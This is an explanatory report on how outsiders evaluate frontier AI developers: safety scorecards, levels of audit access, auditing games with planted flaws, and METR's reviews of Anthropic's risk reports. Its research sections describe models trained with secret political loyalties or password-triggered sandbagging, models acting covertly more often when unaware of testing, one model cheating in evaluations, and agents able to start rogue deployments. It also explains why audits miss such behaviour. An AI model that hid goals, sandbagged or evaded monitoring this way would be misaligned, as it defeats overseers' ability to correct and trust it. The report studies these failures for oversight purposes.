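Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The SaferAI team scored only the text of the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help, and makes detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind hedges more, writing for example that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed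 necessary". The Future of Life Institute's panel also considered safety research, testing and incidents, where Google DeepMind has a stronger record.

Different weights on disclosure and practice explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and its panel still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers may have interpreted the same kind of evidence differently, or the frameworks may have changed. Either way, a lead of one percentage point is too small to mean much.

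### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT grade companies only on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and electricity, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Some directly concern outside testing, such as whether the company publishes the code and prompts needed to rerun its risk tests. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

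No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities. A model that saw the test questions in training may score higher than its abilities warrant, and outsiders can't correct the published score without knowing the overlap.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it trained for. The mix of companies changed too. Still, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and some companies have stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but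 not in 2025. So transparency has declined in some respects, but the 17-point drop doesn't measure the size of that decline.

### Broken and weakened promises

The easiest promise to check is the one companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). xAI published a framework that committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

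More often, a company rewrites the promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic now says only that it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. SaferAI's score of 34% is for the older version of Anthropic's policy, which already had an exception. If a rival built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

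This reasoning has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But one of the institute's reviewers pointed out that all the developers now make this excuse, so each can cite the others and none has to stop. A conditional pledge is also harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to know what the company believed about its rivals' models at the time.

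Companies can legitimately revise some of their promises as they learn which tests and safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of these changes with reasons, because without it outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is applying what it learned or weakening its commitments.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights against theft. Part of that difference may be in what outsiders can see, since anyone can look for a watermark but companies rarely disclose what they spend on security.

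### Objections to the scores

All these scores reward what a company writes down. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with good practices and thin documents could score below one with detailed promises that it ignores. A company could also score well for hiring auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. The researchers reply that companies should document their practices publicly, since nobody can hold a company to a promise it hasn't made. That justifies using the scores to measure accountability, but not safety. The Future of Life Institute gets closer to measuring practice by including benchmarks and incidents, but it says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

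Wan and colleagues avoid most of this objection because they claim to measure only disclosure. But their scores depend on how thorough the search is. For six companies that sent no report, they had an AI agent repeat the researchers' search. On average, the agent found evidence for 13 indicators per company that the researchers had overlooked, and missed evidence for 8 that they had found. As a further safeguard, all 13 companies could comment on their draft scores. Their comments raised the average score by almost ten points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

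Reviewers' judgement is a problem for all three teams. Wan and colleagues had two people score each indicator separately, and the two agreed in 89.4% of cases, which suggests that the definitions are clear but doesn't show that the indicators are the right ones. For example, a company gets as much credit for disclosing the water it used in training as for naming the outsiders who tested its model's risks. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and recalculate. The Future of Life Institute names its reviewers and publishes the evidence they saw, but keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C came from agreement or from a mixture of Bs and Ds.

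The institute can also be accused of grading companies on its own politics. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute leaves the grading to outside experts, but it chooses them, partly for having no conflicts of interest. Its main concern, existential safety, lowers the leading companies' grades. By a rough calculation from its published figures, removing that domain would raise Anthropic from C+ to B- and OpenAI from C to C+, but the order of the top four would stay the same. SaferAI has a conflict of interest too, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in its ranking.

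### Whether companies respond

The clearest evidence that companies responded comes from the 2024 transparency index, for which the researchers first asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen did, and on average they disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of the disclosures were minor, such as clarifying that a company used no human labour to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Fewer companies cooperated in 2025. The researchers contacted 23 and received reports from seven, and one of the others said its team was too busy.

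Evidence of changes in safety practice is weaker. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and almost the same a year later. Over that year OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28, Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The grades may have contributed to the improvements, but companies were also updating their frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached, and reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude changed after a change of leadership.

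In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, after three editions of the index had graded it. The companies named in *Gender Shades* reacted to bad publicity within months, but they only had to improve a product, whereas a company that keeps a promise to pause may lose its lead.

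## What each level of access lets an evaluator establish

When a claim is about a model's behaviour rather than a company's documents, how much an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets them see. For example, the claim "this model has no hidden harmful behaviour" is hard to test because a model with such a behaviour would look normal nearly all the time.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately built models for which the claim is false by training three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen to favour one politician. In about 70% of test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four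 kinds of access, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the politician might examine such a model with any of them.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. This is enough to run sets of test questions, attacks written by hand, and attacks developed on an open-weight model and then tried on the closed one. If any of these brings out harmful behaviour that the developer claims the model won't produce, the claim is false. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, because the auditor sees how the actual system behaves without needing to understand its internals.

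Tests that find nothing establish much less, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Lamerton and Roger used five black-box techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the first words of its answer for it. These found nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Some attempts succeeded once the auditor knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, but no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model. Lamerton and Roger wrote only ten prompts per technique, so a more persistent auditor might do better. But Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model, also couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from unmodified ones without the name.

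Casper and colleagues also object to relying on black-box tests because a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

### Grey-box access

An evaluator with grey-box access also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as its written reasoning or the probability it gave to each possible next word. The probabilities show whether an attack is getting closer to working, so the evaluator can improve it step by step. The reasoning may show that the model recognizes someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness.

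Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 in the middle of tests. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the outputs would have underestimated how often o3 acts covertly when it doesn't suspect a test. The experiment required permission to change the model's reasoning as well as read it.

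However, a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview and found written evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. It could detect the unwritten awareness only by examining the model's internals.

### White-box access

White-box access covers the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. With this access, an evaluator can calculate rather than guess which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. The evaluator can also alter the activations directly, which may set off a hidden behaviour even if nobody has found an input that triggers it. Finally, the evaluator can train the model further, which can bring out abilities that the developer's safety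 training hid.

These tests can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent, which is very hard to get from conversation alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers that way. For the loyal Qwen models, an evaluator might look for activations that respond to one politician and not to others, although Lamerton and Roger didn't try this.

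The main error evaluators can still make is misreading the model's internals. A program meant to detect deception may have learned to detect something else. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including its training data, code, logs, internal test results and staff. It would probably be the quickest way to find the loyalty to the politician. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each was. The model identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher shares. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with secret loyalties and similar tampering, recommends combining audits of training data with white-box tests. However,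 an outside evaluator has to trust that the company handed over all the data it used.

Documents and staff also help the evaluator decide what to test. If the company's results show that it tested only in English, for example, the evaluator can start with other languages.

This access matters even more for claims about a company than for claims about a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, which they call portfolio blindness, where an evaluator can correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with broader permissions.

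Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access, and that every audit report should state what access the auditor had. They quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Both sides had an interest in the question, since Google was lobbying on a law that might have forced it to open its systems, and three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, whose evaluations depend on access.

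### Auditing exercises with planted flaws

Casper and colleagues show that evaluators with more access can run more tests, but not that they find more flaws. Researchers study whether they do with auditing games, in which one team plants flaws in models and another tries to find them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

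A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. They then had 80 more hours and could train each model on up to sixteen correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging all five.

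Permission to train the models helped, though the extra time may have too. Training on a single correct answer brought both sandbaggers up to their full ability. But training also sometimes improved the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging before a test, whether or not anyone has detected it. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a success rate, and this was a hard case because the red team was trying to fool the investigators.

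In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

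With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools that had a second AI model write many varied prompts for techniques such as making the target continue a raw text. With these, the agent succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on those with the strongest training in secrecy.

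This was partly because the extra tools distracted the agent. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other runs, a tool produced the right clue but the agent didn't understand it.

Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used 163 models with planted biases. All three of its white-box methods helped the auditing agent find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), auditors looked for poisoned training data by comparing a model's next-word probabilities before and after the suspect training. Access to the model's internal states did not improve the audit. The paper calls its method black-box, though Casper and colleagues would call it grey-box because it uses probabilities.

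These findings don't justify refusing white-box access, since an evaluator who has it can still run every black-box test. The AI investigators were also fairly small models, and more capable ones might use the same tools better. But evaluators who ask for deeper access should be able to say what they would do with it. The evidence is better for training the model and reading its data than for most ways of interpreting activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

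### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels combine access with time, methods and the auditor's independence. At every level, the auditor still takes something on trust:

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with reasoning and probabilities; some documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
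| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of data and logs, decision records, interviews | The samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
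| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose guesses, as Brundage and colleagues say themselves.

An AAL-1 auditor could say that it had found no hidden harmful behaviour in three weeks of testing. It would rely on the company's formal statements, called attestations, for facts about how the model was trained. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model it was testing was the one customers were using. These checks could expose carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a determined effort to hide something.

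In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" because outside assessments were short, concerned one system and relied heavily on the company's word. Only a few recent assessments had reached that level. The researchers expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect secrets. Later in 2026, Anthropic granted METR employee-level access, which lets an evaluator see much more than AAL-1 does, but an AAL also depends on what the evaluator checks.

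The top two levels need technology that isn't ready. To rule out a secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, using cryptographic records of what each large job did. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to confirm that the chips producing those records were genuine, partly by destroying some of them to look for tampering. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors whose pay doesn't come from the company, and Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation scheme. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

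### Why developers limit access, and how to make it safer

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters that protect the public version. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Department of Commerce, says outside access can endanger trade secrets, controls against misuse, and the privacy of people whose information is in the data. Evaluators who test a model without its safeguards may also produce the instructions that the safeguards are meant to block.

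Casper and colleagues reply that developers already take similar risks with their own staff. Employees know far more than a visiting auditor, and rivals regularly recruit them. Companies could require auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do, though Casper and colleagues concede that these agreements may restrain outsiders less effectively without legal backing.

Technical measures can reduce the risk further. A research API lets the evaluator run white-box tests on the developer's computers without copying the weights. Such an API is hard to design because some harmless-looking results, such as certain products of weights and activations, could let the evaluator reconstruct part of the model. Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator a mock model and mock data. The evaluator writes a test that works on these, and the developer runs it on the real ones.

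If a test requires direct access to the model's weights, the evaluator can work in a secure room at the company. This gives the evaluator more freedom than an API does, but it requires travel. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that any arrangement must protect the evaluator's secrets, including its test questions, as well as the developer's. One way is to run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the code can use the model and the questions without showing either to the other party. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips with software from the non-profit OpenMined. According to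 Brundage and colleagues, such trials have involved only small systems that no customer uses, so they don't show whether the method would work for a leading model.

### Access is not evidence

In September 2026, after leading developers had promised to let evaluators into their operations, the American think tank Brookings published an article titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. That claim fits Taylor's study, where the blue team misjudged three of the five models despite having their weights and 240 person-hours.

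Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what the developer claims, what the test measured, and what evidence connects the two. A claim that a model has "no hidden harmful behaviour" applies to every situation in which someone might use it, but a test covers only some of them. Even an evaluator with every kind of access has to argue that the tested situations are representative. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to systems and groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

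Deeper access doesn't fix a badly designed experiment. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed tests for scheming and found that many relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* An evaluator who finds the words "this may be a test" in a model's reasoning has such an anecdote. The experiment on o3 was better evidence because it compared the model's behaviour with and without such thoughts.

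## Outside reviews of risk reports and incidents

A developer also has to argue that its tests support its conclusions, and Anthropic does so in its risk reports. The latest, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and has a chapter on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In that chapter, Anthropic uses eight claims to reach an overall estimate of the risk. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports it with four smaller claims, about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and its tests for misaligned behaviour. In other claims, Anthropic argues that it would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

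An outside reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion. METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic's arguments:

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed, but found parts of the reasoning overconfident |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but was unsure whether tests would expose hidden goals |
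| May 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it |
| October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models is low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk all five times. This could mean that Anthropic is careful or that METR is lenient. METR's reasons are more informative than its verdicts, because it sometimes accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

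### How a review proceeds

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure that Anthropic and METR worked out in the summer of 2025. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft of its report and marked the passages it planned to redact before publication. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also shared a critique by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a capability threshold.

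METR then wrote down the assumptions its verdict would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic had told METR about any surprising new feature that could make the model more dangerous. Anthropic answered with attestations, which METR wasn't allowed to publish.

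METR tried to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, who contradicted nothing important, so this was a very weak check. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which might be more useful because someone who knows that an answer is false could object.

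METR then asked follow-up questions on five topics, including how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had reported a concern about the risk report. Anthropic answered some in writing and others on calls. METR couldn't verify everything Anthropic told it. For instance, it had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

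In the published review, METR assessed whether Anthropic had presented enough evidence for each major claim, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR called issues "significant" if they created real uncertainty about a claim and "critical" if they were likely to overturn the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues.

METR also reviewed the redactions. It considered whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good, whether the public's interest outweighed them, and whether the hidden text mattered to any disagreement. A review like this can tell readers whether the text they can't see changes the argument. METR found these redactions small and mostly unimportant. At its suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some important redacted evidence about the differences between its models.

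Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information, as their nondisclosure agreement required. It asked for no changes and linked to the review from its own report.

### What a follow-up question uncovered

The report under review, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to that outcome, including a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

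METR accepted the first of these arguments and mostly accepted the other two. It mainly doubted Anthropic's assumption that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception and that the plan would appear in its written reasoning. METR replied that deception might not need much planning. Training might have given the model a habit of leaving certain thoughts unwritten, and the model might also recognise a test without writing that it had. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

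The doubt depended on how Opus 4 was trained. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

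This episode is some of the best evidence that these reviews are useful. METR had no access to the training process and couldn't have found the error itself, but its question led Anthropic to find it. The episode also shows that an attestation can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive.

The number of significant issues fell from six to three during the review, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than the change in totals shows. But the public saw only the corrected report. For later reports, METR therefore published one review of the version it first received and another of the revised version, and recommended that people read the first review.

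### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. It could no longer rely so heavily on the model's incompetence, so it argued instead that its usual training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found no evidence of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It added that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason in secret would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

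METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR at least mostly agreed with every other major claim in the report except one: it was "uncertain" whether the tests would expose hidden goals. Many of the tests used situations that the model might recognise as artificial, and Anthropic hadn't investigated in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the abilities of Anthropic's models, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. This misbehaviour didn't amount to a dangerous plan, but it suggested that other behaviours might have gone unnoticed.

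METR's other main objection was about the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the model's system card, five had originally said that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after someone at Anthropic followed up. The employees may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR pointed out that the follow-up may have pressured them.

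METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and some of the private answers made the report look stronger. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR initially had a significant objection to the evidence, but reduced it to a minor one after seeing more of the results. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic's staff had given those a basic check by hand.

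Anthropic told METR that the report's experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do such tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

METR sent Anthropic its draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. The revisions allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, but the objection about recognising tests remained. One of the significant issues it dropped was that Anthropic hadn't stated clearly and in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

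Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, a right METR said it wanted to remove from future agreements. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained.

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued that the field isn't ready for much of the "verifying" that people now expect from outsiders. She wrote that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. The Opus 4.6 review supports her point. METR could check how many people were in a survey, but whether "very low" was the right description remained a matter of judgement.

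### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

In its broader risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence was inadequate. The report again relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of the work.

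METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Even after Anthropic revised the text, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

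METR agreed with Anthropic, but it said Anthropic didn't have a good enough argument at the time it decided how to use the model. Anthropic had to make that decision before most of the later evidence existed.

METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, but Anthropic could apply that advice only to later models. Reviewers can avoid this problem by examining an experiment's method before the experiment is finished, as METR did for OpenAI's hostile-training experiment on gpt-oss. METR's *Updates* include an October 2025 summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response. A company could accept ten easy suggestions and decline the one that would have changed the result, so OpenAI's reasons for declining some of the advice are more useful than a count of the recommendations it adopted.

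### Anthropic's August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they relied solely on the internal version of the report and call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, but did neither. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

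SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, Reuters reported. That chapter would be hard to assess from the text alone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and retroactively raised its estimate of one category of risk. A reviewer who had read only a description of the safeguards would probably have missed the gap too.

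Anthropic gave METR much more material for the chapter on automated research. METR read the private version of the report and received extensive unpublished data, which it also used for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

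The private version also let METR see how Anthropic had simplified its findings for the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one example. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence may have been true, but it left out most of this uncertainty. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

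The separate assessment took eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own trial with programmers gives good reason to distrust such impressions.

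Outsiders can't check much of METR's review because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

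Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. That concern is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic. METR saw far more in November 2026 than in the 2025 pilot, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust, whereas they could follow nearly all of it in the pilot.

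### The Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already chosen the question and written the argument. In a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR chose the question and wrote the argument itself. It assessed the AI agents that these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

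METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. METR wrote its public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from the approved information. Unlike in some of METR's earlier agreements, no company had the right to approve the public report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response.

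In the report, METR assessed whether the companies' own agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence under means (what harm the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

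Because the exercise covered whole companies, it could include models that had never been released. It also let METR see whether four competitors had the same problem. But METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so readers can't tell which company was most at risk.

METR is unusually frank about the other compromises it made. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. It says some interesting supporting details were lost this way. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and didn't consider particularly relevant to the main question.

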